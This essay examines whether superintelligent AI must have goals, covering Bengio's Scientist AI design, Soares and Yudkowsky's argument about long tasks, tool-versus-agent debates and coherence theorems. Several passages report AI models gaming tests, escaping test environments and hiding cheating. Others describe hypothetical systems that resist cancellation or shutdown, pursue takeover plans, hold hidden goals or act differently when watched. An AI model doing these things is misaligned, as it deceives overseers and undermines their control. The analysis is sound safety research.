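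They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail must wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors often share a cause, though. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that reason.

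The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This claim needs to hold quite firmly, because the rarity of dangerous predictors is little reassurance. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. Comparing only predictors with similar scores partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't show that the features training favours among those predictors are unrelated to danger.

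The result also assumes a neutral prior and data that nobody has selected to produce harmful predictions. The theorem's measure of danger is relative to the ideal Bayesian estimate, which can itself be wrong. If nothing in the data hints that a new chemical is toxic, the Predictor can honestly predict that it is safe. The theorem does not cover misuse or the interaction of several Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor is consequence-invariant, a smaller result that bears more directly on whether a superintelligence *must* have goals. A permitted reshuffling changes neither the prior nor the past data, so it can't change the probabilities that follow from them. With a good prior and enough data, this predictor would understand the world extremely well, and its definition includes no preferred outcome. Superintelligent prediction without goals is therefore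 at least a coherent idea. But no computer could calculate the ideal exactly, and the proof doesn't show that training can come close to it without introducing goals.

Yudkowsky's claim that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think applies to this approximation. Limited computing power forces the system to consider some hypotheses and neglect others, and the Explainer, which generates the hypotheses, makes that selection. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that the Explainer need not be neutral, since a separate estimator judges whatever it proposes. A biased Explainer could still leave out the hypothesis that mattered, and the estimator's judgments would then not take it into account.

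The engineering is much less advanced than the mathematics. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what the data-sorting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It proposes training the Predictor from scratch, though it suggests retraining an existing language model as an early test. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros to a joint project around Scientist AI, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

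### Goals that arise inside the Predictor

A capable network might develop an internal process with its own goal, even though nobody rewarded one. The network could then answer accurately most of the time but falsely when that served the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that either the process's planning would appear in the Explainer's written reasoning, where people could find it, or the process would produce a pattern of false safety estimates, which training penalises. They concede that the network may contain beliefs that never appear in its written output, and that the problem of extracting all of its knowledge is only partly solved.

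The penalty for false answers could be small. Training averages errors over an enormous number of questions, so false answers to one question in a million barely change the average. The proposed remedy is to give questions about safety a guaranteed share of the weight. The argument is also limited to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, which are said to include escape from human oversight. That classification is debatable, because an agent that asks to copy itself to an outside server may need only one mistaken approval.

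*AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more cautious role for the design, as one of several protections. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the likely benefits and harms, and partly independent controls would supplement its forecast. Because these controls don't share the Predictor's training, they could catch a false estimate.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

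A short program can turn any good predictor into an agent. To double a shop's sales, for example, the program lists some possible actions and uses the predictor to estimate the probability that each would work. If the estimates are 20%, 45% and 80%, it carries out the third action, then repeats the process for the next step. The predictor still only predicts, but the combined system chooses actions to bring about an outcome.

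Bengio described this construction in April 2026, in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He now regards it as the next stage of the research. A person would set the goal openly, and the program would also check whether each action met a safety goal. He aims to rule out harm caused by an AI's hidden goals, but this would not stop people from misusing the AI. He thinks modified training could give the agent guarantees similar to the Predictor's, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work.

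Instrumental convergence can occur without a hidden drive, however. If the shop would sell more after taking over its supplier's computers, an honest Predictor will predict that, and the program will choose the takeover unless the answer to the safety question rules it out. The more plans the program searches, the harder it is to rely on that question. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 100,000 are harmful, and the Predictor wrongly clears one in a thousand of the harmful ones. Then 100 harmful plans pass. If breaking the rules helps to increase sales, the highest-scoring plan may well be one of those 100.

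Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for the Predictor, because training does not optimise against it. But an agent that searches for the best permitted plan does optimise against the definition, so the theorem offers much less reassurance about such an agent.

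### Choosing experiments

Scientists learn much by intervening, and a system that never intervenes might learn more slowly. Bengio and colleagues answered in 2025 that probabilities are enough to design good experiments. In the lake example, both theories might give warm water a probability of 80%, so checking whether the water is warm would not help researchers choose between them. If the poisoning theory gives a 95% probability of solvent in the water and the algae theory gives 5%, a chemical test is far more useful. Finding solvent would raise the probability of the poisoning theory from 70% to about 98%, and finding none would lower it to about 11%. A program can compare the two tests using these probabilities, and no system has to be rewarded for discoveries.

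The Predictor would have no drive to run either test. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor averages over them, and people can decide whether it is worth running an experiment to learn which is right.

That works well for one lake, but a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments a day, each depending on the last, can't wait for a person to approve every one. Bengio and colleagues would let audited scaffold code gather information, provided that any learned component is judged only by how much it improves predictions, not by any other result in the world. The code would still choose actions, and a program that reserved more and more laboratory time to improve its predictions would be pursuing an outcome. The separation between prediction and action therefore weakens as research becomes more automated, even if the Predictor itself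 stays neutral.

### Would it be good enough to use?

Bengio and colleagues argue that the design need not lose any of a language model's knowledge. In principle, developers could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the Predictor how probable each continuation of a text is. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it. Bengio also suggests that learning what is true could make the system more capable. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably be investing heavily in a method that gave better results. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

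The ban on learning from consequences could limit the Predictor's abilities more than any change to the data. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt long tasks and rewarding success, which the Predictor's training rules out. An agent built around the Predictor would have to find good plans by querying it, and evaluating each plan would take computing time. This matters less for a guardrail, because judging a proposed action can be easier than inventing one. But the guardrail would still need to be capable enough to assess whatever the most capable agents propose.

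Cost is the more immediate obstacle. LawZero started with 40 million dollars from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, while a model at the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio accepts that it may not work in time, but says the stakes justify trying several approaches at once.

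## The case that great capability brings goals with it

Bengio's design depends on building an intelligent system without goals. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that developers can do this with a system able to finish long, difficult projects. Gwern argues that even a tool would become more intelligent if it could act. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, argues that a good enough tool may advise its owners to turn it into an agent.

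### Steering round obstacles

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares (2023) uses "wants" in a deliberately minimal, behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say so without knowing anything about how it works inside. A chess program already meets this definition within the game of chess.

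Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a battery that survives 5,000 charges. The system first tries an additive, which corrodes the casing. It then tries a protective coating, which cracks in the cold. A third design works in the laboratory, but the only supplier of one ingredient goes out of business. A system that followed a fixed list of steps would have failed at the first surprise, and one that took up a new question after each failure, such as why the casing corroded, might never produce a battery. To succeed, the system has to notice each failure, work out the cause and find another route, while still aiming at the same battery. For Soares, wanting the battery amounts to this persistence. He finds the connection between wanting and success at such tasks almost tautological, and says it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at them without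 more wanting.

If the system wrote the whole plan in advance for people to carry out, which might seem safer, the plan would have to cover every way the experiments could turn out. Soares made this argument in a comment that readers later quoted under his essay. If the battery project needs twelve experiments and each has ten possible results, there are $10^{12}$, or a trillion, sequences to plan for. The system would also have to work out what each surprising result would mean, including results that never happen, whereas a system that reasons during the project only has to interpret the results it gets.

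Soares therefore thinks that someone who demands a complete plan will get one of four results. The system may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory. It may produce a plan that includes running a reasoning system throughout the project. Or it may request the latest observations and return only the next step, which people may not understand. The first two results are useless, and the other two leave people relying on a system that keeps directing the project.

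Soares adds that the system's wants need not match what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control. Training an AI to finish projects might likewise give it a mix of aims that happened to accompany success in training. If the system is very good at overcoming obstacles, it might treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. For example, if a manager cancels the battery project after the third failure, the system could accept that the job is over or try to get around the cancellation.

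Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument from the way developers produce AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes AIs as "grown, not crafted". Developers choose a training process and keep whatever succeeds at it, so they cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. Longer tasks also require more initiative. When OpenAI's model o1 encountered broken tests, it escaped its test environment to fix them. Without being asked to cheat, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests, and some users reported that it hid the cheating in other files.

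These cases are good evidence that trained systems get around obstacles in ways their developers didn't intend. They are weaker evidence that the systems have lasting goals, because each system was trying to complete its assigned task, even if it misunderstood or disregarded what the user wanted.

### Wanting one result and wanting anything more

In the discussion under Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell whether a system wants an outcome or only plans for it. The test is to ask a system that is good at finding actions that maximise X to maximise Y instead. It may still pursue X, or it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences. The company with the battery project could ask the same system how to close the project cheaply. A system that only plans would explain how to sell the equipment, while one that wanted the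 battery would have reason to distort its answer.

Chess programs are a real example of the second possibility. In analysis mode, a program plans for whichever side the user picks. It can search for White's best move and then for Black's, and searching hard for a White win does not weaken its later search for a Black one.

Christiano argued that Soares's definition covers too much. A language model that suggests a new approach whenever the last one fails already "wants" things in this sense, but the user can change what it wants by typing a different instruction. Arguments for AI risk depend on wants that people cannot easily control or test for. He did expect more capable systems to want things, but for a reason less related to the length of the task. A system that earns high reward in many different settings may come to want the reward itself, or something that always accompanied it during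 training.

A defender of Soares answered that a want is still a want even if people can see and change it. On this reading, Soares claims only that a system that is good at long tasks will have wants, and whether people could control those wants is a separate question. This reading fits the essay's title, but it leaves the essay's last step unsupported, because a system whose wants people can change with an instruction has no reason to treat shutdown as an obstacle.

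The system and its user can also split the search. Another participant imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews one hour of the AI's work at a time and rates how well it seems to serve the long-term objective. The system would learn from the ratings to take steps that look good to the reviewer, and the reviewer would supply much of the persistence. In the battery project, a chemist would read about the cracked coating, decide that the battery was still worth pursuing and ask for another idea. Companies already reach distant goals with the help of employees who mostly care about doing this week's work well.

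Under this arrangement, the project could take longer or fail, because the reviewer may reject a good step whose purpose isn't obvious or approve a bad one that sounds sensible. Nobody in the discussion could say how large this loss would be. The participant who proposed the arrangement also allowed that language-model agents might no longer be reassuring if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. At the time of the discussion, their ability came mainly from imitating people and from the program that engineers had written around the model. The exception matters more now because developers have since added reinforcement learning.

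A later review of Soares's essay points out that a system can have more than one want. It could want both to finish the battery and to act with integrity, and the second want could take priority whenever the two conflict. Many people have long-term ambitions and still accept being told to stop. Developers would find it difficult to train the second want to be strong enough, but because it is possible, persistence on a task doesn't by itself imply resistance to shutdown.

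The reviewer also notes that when a language model does little to pursue long-term goals on its own, people who fear AI agents are relieved, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company are disappointed. Work that brings investors closer to the AI they want will also give people who fear agents more reason to worry.

### How far understanding can go without agency

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. As Shah (2022) summarises it, plans with very large effects on the world are "consequentialist", meaning that the simplest way to get them is a process that chooses actions for their consequences. Developers will therefore probably find that way first. Ngo thought that AI could become much better than humans at understanding the world while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

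In a September 2021 chat, Ngo disagreed with Yudkowsky and attributed human ambition to human history. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded those who gained power, but almost nothing selected them for doing science. Ngo argued that a neural network trained on scientific questions would face very different pressures. He cited the language model GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little agency.

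Yudkowsky replied that skills which look separate often share most of their parts. For example, a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones. Humans prove theorems and manipulate people with the same brains, which evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. A mathematician also pursues goals, since she proves smaller results on the way to a larger one. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked agency because it had memorised many shallow patterns, and he doubted that making such models larger would be enough to reach general intelligence.

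They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, and the proof need not mention anything in the physical world. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent, with a separate search program directing it. Science was harder, he said, because the system must form hypotheses about the real world. A system that only interpreted observations it had no part in collecting would be more dangerous than a theorem-prover, but perhaps less dangerous than one that also had to plan experiments. Bengio's Predictor also runs into difficulty with planning experiments.

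Ngo suggested that agency also comes in degrees. Developers might train an AI scientist on experiments lasting a few hours or days, so that it reasoned well for that long but stopped reasoning coherently after a week or a month. Yudkowsky doubted that the system would stay limited to the lengths it was trained on. He said that a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000, roughly ten times as many. A hundredfold increase wouldn't have surprised him either, though it would have surprised Ngo a little. If the same factors applied to research, a system trained on one-day projects might manage projects of ten days, or of more than three months.

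Yudkowsky also made a concession that bears on whether superintelligence *must* have goals. He said that his view of intelligence ruled out very little, and that he was mostly concerned with what methods like today's would produce first. That forecast about engineering is weaker than his early claim about oracles.

Yudkowsky's forecast depended partly on what he wanted the AI to do. He believed that humanity would survive only if the first developers of very powerful AI used it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He could think of no way to do that with a system that only proved theorems or recognised patterns. Ngo expected people to begin with less drastic uses, such as creating wealth and advancing science, and hoped that AI could help with safety research before it became dangerous. Someone who would be satisfied with better medicines can accept Yudkowsky's view of what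 stopping other developers would require and still hope that a less agentic system will be enough.

The history of AI somewhat supports Ngo. He begins *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* by observing that machines met several of the field's grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Ngo asked whether "consequentialism" might mislead people as the idea of recursive self-improvement had, since deep learning had produced powerful abilities without any system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky answered that consequentialism was a different and much simpler idea.

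GPT-3 fits both Yudkowsky's and Ngo's views. Yudkowsky took its breadth as evidence that abilities generalise more than his opponents had expected, while Ngo took its passivity as evidence that a system can come to understand many subjects without becoming ambitious. The deeper problem is that Yudkowsky never described the shared machinery in enough detail for others to check. He said he had tried several times, including through theorems about consistent choice. He also said people probably needed to work through exercises before they could see it, which may be true but gives sceptics little to examine.

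### Why acting might make a system more intelligent

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from what users want. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy to skip the driving. People also slow things down. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Eventually, people also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

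Gwern's more original argument is that agents would be better even at pure reasoning, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer knows only that an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and needs the melting point to within a degree. She would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Gwern cites a result of this kind for a simple learning problem. The number of examples needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$ if the learner takes them as they come, but only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if it chooses them.

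The same reasoning applies to other choices. A network can decide which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard case, and a program can search for better network designs. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in those records. A system that learns only from expert games can also be helpless against a strategy so bad that no expert would try it.

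Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time to benefit from exploration. Gwern admits that it doesn't rule out the two being equally intelligent.

Much of the argument depends on a very wide sense of "action". Choosing the next temperature to test counts as an action, but a few lines of code can do it without preferring one melting point to another. Concentrating on part of an input also counts, and GPT-3, Ngo's example of a system with little agency, does this constantly. Developers can get these gains without giving a system any goal outside its own computation.

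The argument is stronger where learning depends on real consequences. Random arm movements are unlikely to include a successful grip, so a robot has to try something, see what happens and try again. A superintelligence that learned only from existing records could miss a great deal in such fields. People or simple programs could run the trials for it, as Bengio proposes, though this would be somewhat slower. Gwern's agents are harder to build and can require much more computing power to train, but he expects their lead to grow as hardware improves.

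As with Drexler's services, an advantage for agents would not rule out a superintelligent tool, so Gwern's argument is mainly evidence about what people will choose to build.

He also doubts that Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, is one. Its owner presumably tests different versions on users to increase usage and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, the traffic changes, and the program receives data about the new traffic. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent". The route-finding program still only returns routes, but the company, the program and the drivers together form a system directed towards more use of the product. Bengio's rules for training forbid this kind of selection, but most companies have no reason to adopt them.

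### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, considers a tool whose only job is to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It might be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan might arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

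Suppose a charity asks a tool how to deliver vaccines to 1,000 villages before the vaccines spoil. They reach 700 villages in time if staff direct the trucks using the tool's maps, and 900 if the tool directs the trucks itself and reroutes them every minute. A tool that ranks plans by the number of villages reached will favor the plan that puts it in control. The charity could forbid plans that give software control of the trucks, but the best remaining plan might still give the tool nearly as much influence. Under that plan, drivers would ask the tool for instructions every five minutes and always obey, and the vaccines would reach 880 villages.

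One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because that would violate the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and carrying out that plan can still turn the tool into an agent. He seems right, because limiting the tool's own activity does not limit what people do after reading its answer. He conceded that he had shown his point only for a simple invented case, and that the real question was how far it applied to realistic systems.

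He goes too far when he concludes that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent. In the vaccine example, the tool ranks the plan first because it reaches the most villages. If a rival company's software could reach 950 villages, a tool without motives would recommend the rival, while a tool that wanted control would find reasons to prefer its own plan. Developers could test real systems this way, and a consistent preference for the weaker plan would be much more worrying than an honest report that automation works better.

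Honest advice can still lead to the result Armstrong fears, because the charity may follow the advice. People would then have knowingly created the agent to pursue a goal they chose, and the danger would depend on how well that goal and its limits captured what they cared about.

### What would count against the thesis

If wanting a result only means steering towards it until a task is done, every long task that an AI completes will confirm Soares's thesis, and no observation could count against it. Several commenters on his essay asked for something more testable. One gave a 70% chance that AI would be able, by 1 December 2025, to write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Blind readers could settle the first prediction,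 but there was no agreed test for the second, and another commenter replied that defining "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement.

When asked which tasks would require an AI to want something, a third participant quoted a test that Soares had suggested in another discussion. Developers would train a model on nothing written after 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do and see whether it reinvented some fairly subtle later proposals. Reinventing them would be impressive evidence of original thought, but it would not show whether the model wanted anything.

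Christiano's reframed question is a better starting point. Developers could give systems projects that last weeks and involve real failures, then cancel the project or reverse its aim halfway through. If long-horizon ability brings goals that outlast the task, the systems best at such projects should more often keep pursuing the old aim, for instance by hiding unfinished work or giving poor advice about how to close the project. The thesis would be much weaker if systems with heavy trial-and-error training could run projects for months and still drop them as readily as a chess program changes sides. Developers would have to make the cancellation look like ordinary work, because a system that recognised a test might give up the project only while it was being watched.

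## Whether the theorems of rational choice require goals

The theorems about consistent choice that Yudkowsky mentioned to Ngo might prove that intelligence requires goals. A proof would be stronger than any argument from examples, because it would cover every possible design. The argument starts from the fact that someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing for it. A superintelligence would presumably not let that happen, so its choices would have to be consistent, and consistent choices are those of an agent that maximises expected utility. If maximising expected utility means pursuing goals, then every superintelligence has them.

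### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It is about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a voucher with a 70% chance of a beach holiday and a 30% chance of a week at home. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has criticised the argument, lists the theorem's four axioms, which can be put as follows:

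- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the chooser prefers. Someone who prefers the beach to the mountains also prefers a coin flip between the beach and home to a coin flip between the mountains and home.
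- Continuity: if the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a number called its utility, such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility

$$EU(L) = \sum_x p_L(x)\,u(x),$$

where $p_L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ in lottery $L$.

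Suppose a traveller prefers the beach to the mountains and the mountains to staying home. The scale for utility is arbitrary, as it is for temperature, so we can set the beach at 1 and home at 0. If she finds the mountains exactly as good as a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of staying home, their utility is 0.7. An even chance of the mountains or home is then worth 0.35, so she must prefer a 40% chance of the beach and a 60% chance of home, which is worth 0.4.

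The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the theorem as a compact way to write down choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to work out every choice between them. The numbers come from the traveller's preferences and can be anything, so the theorem doesn't determine what she should want. She also need not calculate any utilities in her head.

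### A money pump

The part of the argument about losing money comes from money pumps, sequences of trades that exploit inconsistent preferences, and not from the theorem itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* (2021) gives the example of a trader who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, which violates transitivity.

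Suppose she has an apple and $10, and will pay a cent for any swap she likes. She pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She now has the apple she started with and $9.97. After 333 rounds, she has an apple and one cent.

She has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would never have done worse and would sometimes have done better. In this case, she could have kept the apple. According to coherence arguments, anyone who can't be described as maximising expected utility risks following such a strategy.

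Even if that is true, the risk might not change how she behaves. For it to do so, according to AI Impacts, she has to notice the pattern, which could be hard if her preferences are scattered across many decisions, and the likely losses have to be large enough to be worth her attention. She also has to be able to change her preferences and to treat the loss as a reason to change them. She could instead decide that losing three cents was fine because each swap was an improvement.

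### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018, Shah objected that maximising expected utility does not imply having goals. Imagine a robot that twitches left or right once a second for three seconds. There are eight possible sequences, and this robot produces left, left, right. Now define a utility function over whole histories:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot's policy produces history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

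The robot scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for any behaviour, even twitches controlled by a random number generator, because an observer can write down the function afterwards. A rock maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to staying where it is.

The fruit trader's behavior also counts as rational under this construction, since she might have wanted exactly that series of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares her to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited this traveller, because he wanted a few days in Paris.

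Shah also imagines a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. The AI never has to choose between lotteries, so most of the axioms are irrelevant and the theorem requires little more than transitivity, meaning that if the AI prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Such an AI could presumably be as dangerous as one in our universe, but nobody could deduce from transitivity that it would seize power.

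Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he objects to treating that as a mathematical result. If we assume that a system cares about outcomes and what it cares about is fairly simple, the theorem describes how it should choose under uncertainty. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he only ever meant this conditional claim. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves the claim that superintelligence *must* have goals without a proof.

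### Excluding the artificial utility functions

One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, and not on the actions that led to it. For the fruit trader, a state is a piece of fruit and an amount of money. To accept all three swaps, she would need

$$u(\text{apple}, \$9.97) > u(\text{pear}, \$9.98) > u(\text{quince}, \$9.99) > u(\text{apple}, \$10).$$

So she would have to prefer an apple and $9.97 to an apple and $10. If she likes having more money, no utility function over states is consistent with her choices. But the theorem doesn't require her to like money, so this is an extra assumption, though a very plausible one.

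Limiting utility to states of the world is also an extra assumption. People often care about how something happened, such as whether an election was won fairly, and it may be impossible to tell that from the state of the world once the votes are gone. A system might also follow a rule regardless of results, such as always choosing the option labelled A. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons to expect an AI to care about states, but thinks the argument would then depend on those reasons rather than on the theorems.

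Training is one possible reason. Developers who use reinforcement learning reward later results, so a system that wastes energy going in circles scores poorly and training changes it. Defenders of the coherence argument reply to Shah that training would therefore eliminate preferences for pointless histories. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to care about outcomes. But it depends on how developers train them, so it supports the claim that superintelligence probably *will* have goals. It would not apply to a system like Bengio's Predictor, whose training ignores the effects of its answers.

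In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximiser. This test excludes the artificial utility functions. One program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could simulate the world, compare the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that maximises a utility function under which those exact twitches are best, but it would be much longer and predict no better. For a chess program, assuming that it is trying to win may be the shortest way to predict its moves.

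This explains why the twitching robot seems to have no goal. Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to a person who can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many people can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, and laptops are not about to take over the world. The version about short programs avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on the observer. But it is hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built, because finding the shortest program that predicts the machine's behaviour requires knowing a good deal about that behaviour. With that knowledge, one could ask directly whether the machine would deceive people.

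Fernandez expects that the best way to predict most systems more intelligent than us will be to treat them as maximisers. The claim that superintelligence must have goals depends on this premise, which the definition doesn't establish.

### Inconsistency as a pressure

Grace accepts that consistency does not logically require goals, but thinks it can make them more likely. Shah's construction concerns only behaviour, and Grace argues that what happens inside the system matters too.

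She describes an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. An outside observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

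Grace compares such a program to a parked car with a couple inside. They might be sitting there because they enjoy it, or they might be stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. If they are stuck, they will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

Inconsistency could disappear in several ways. The system might revise its own preferences, its developers might correct it or select a more consistent version, or consistent competitors might replace it. Grace works through self-revision and expects the other cases to be similar.

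She also expects the change to make a system more goal-directed. Suppose it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, with no consistent pattern. After revision, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. Its goals will be much the same as before, but it will waste less in pursuing them. Similarly, a company that rotates through three chief executives, each of whom reverses the last one's policies, will get less done than a company that keeps any one of them.

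No one knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the Allais paradox. In its standard version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million, and many of those same people then choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who takes the certain million to take the 11% chance of $1 million too. Many people who violate independence this way are intelligent and successful, so the pressure on them can't be very strong. But software may be easier to revise than a brain, so AI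 systems might become consistent much faster.

Ngo replied to Grace that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to have inconsistent internal preferences. Grace had moved the discussion from behaviour to internal preferences, but she suggests that a preference is a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes across many circumstances. That definition still describes behaviour, so Shah's construction may still apply.

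Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when the points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die after enough damage, but an engineer designing an artificial liver needs to know about cells and metabolism, and would learn little by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Another participant replied that proving doctors should rank patients by something like health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not how to treat them.

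This objection is strong against using utility functions to explain how an AI works. It is weaker against Grace's gym example, because a developer who can see the user's bank balance can notice the wasted dollar without a theory of preferences. But then the pressure comes from the developer's wishes, and the program may have no preferences of its own.

Shah and Grace ended up largely agreeing. Both distinguish having goals weakly from having them strongly, and think inconsistency could push a system with weak goals toward stronger ones. Shah doubts the step from intelligence to weak goals. He says a very capable collection of expert rules might not care about anything, and he was unsure whether GPT-3 did. Grace likewise says coherence arguments may not apply to a system without preferences, although its makers' preferences and competition could have a similar effect.

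### Avoiding sure losses without a utility function

In 2023, Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument, claiming that the coherence theorems it needs do not exist. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to expected utility, but neither it nor the related theorems show that everyone who violates an axiom risks pursuing a dominated strategy. That claim depends on money-pump arguments, which he thinks fail for the completeness axiom.

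Suppose a job seeker has two offers, one in London and one in Sydney, and can't rank them. She would prefer London with an extra £1,000 to London without it, but the extra money wouldn't make her prefer London to Sydney. So she isn't indifferent between the original offers, because if she were, any improvement to London would make her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. Sydney would need the same utility as London both with and without the extra £1,000, which is impossible because she prefers London with the money.

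An opponent could try to exploit her. She starts with London plus £1,000. He offers her Sydney in exchange, and she agrees because she has no preference. He then offers her London without the £1,000 in exchange for Sydney, and she agrees again, which leaves her £1,000 worse off than when she started.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this. After turning down an option, she never chooses anything she considers worse than that option. Having turned down London plus £1,000, she refuses ordinary London and keeps Sydney. She doesn't consider Sydney worse than what she started with, so she has lost nothing by her own standards. The rule also didn't make her act against a preference, because she had none between Sydney and ordinary London.

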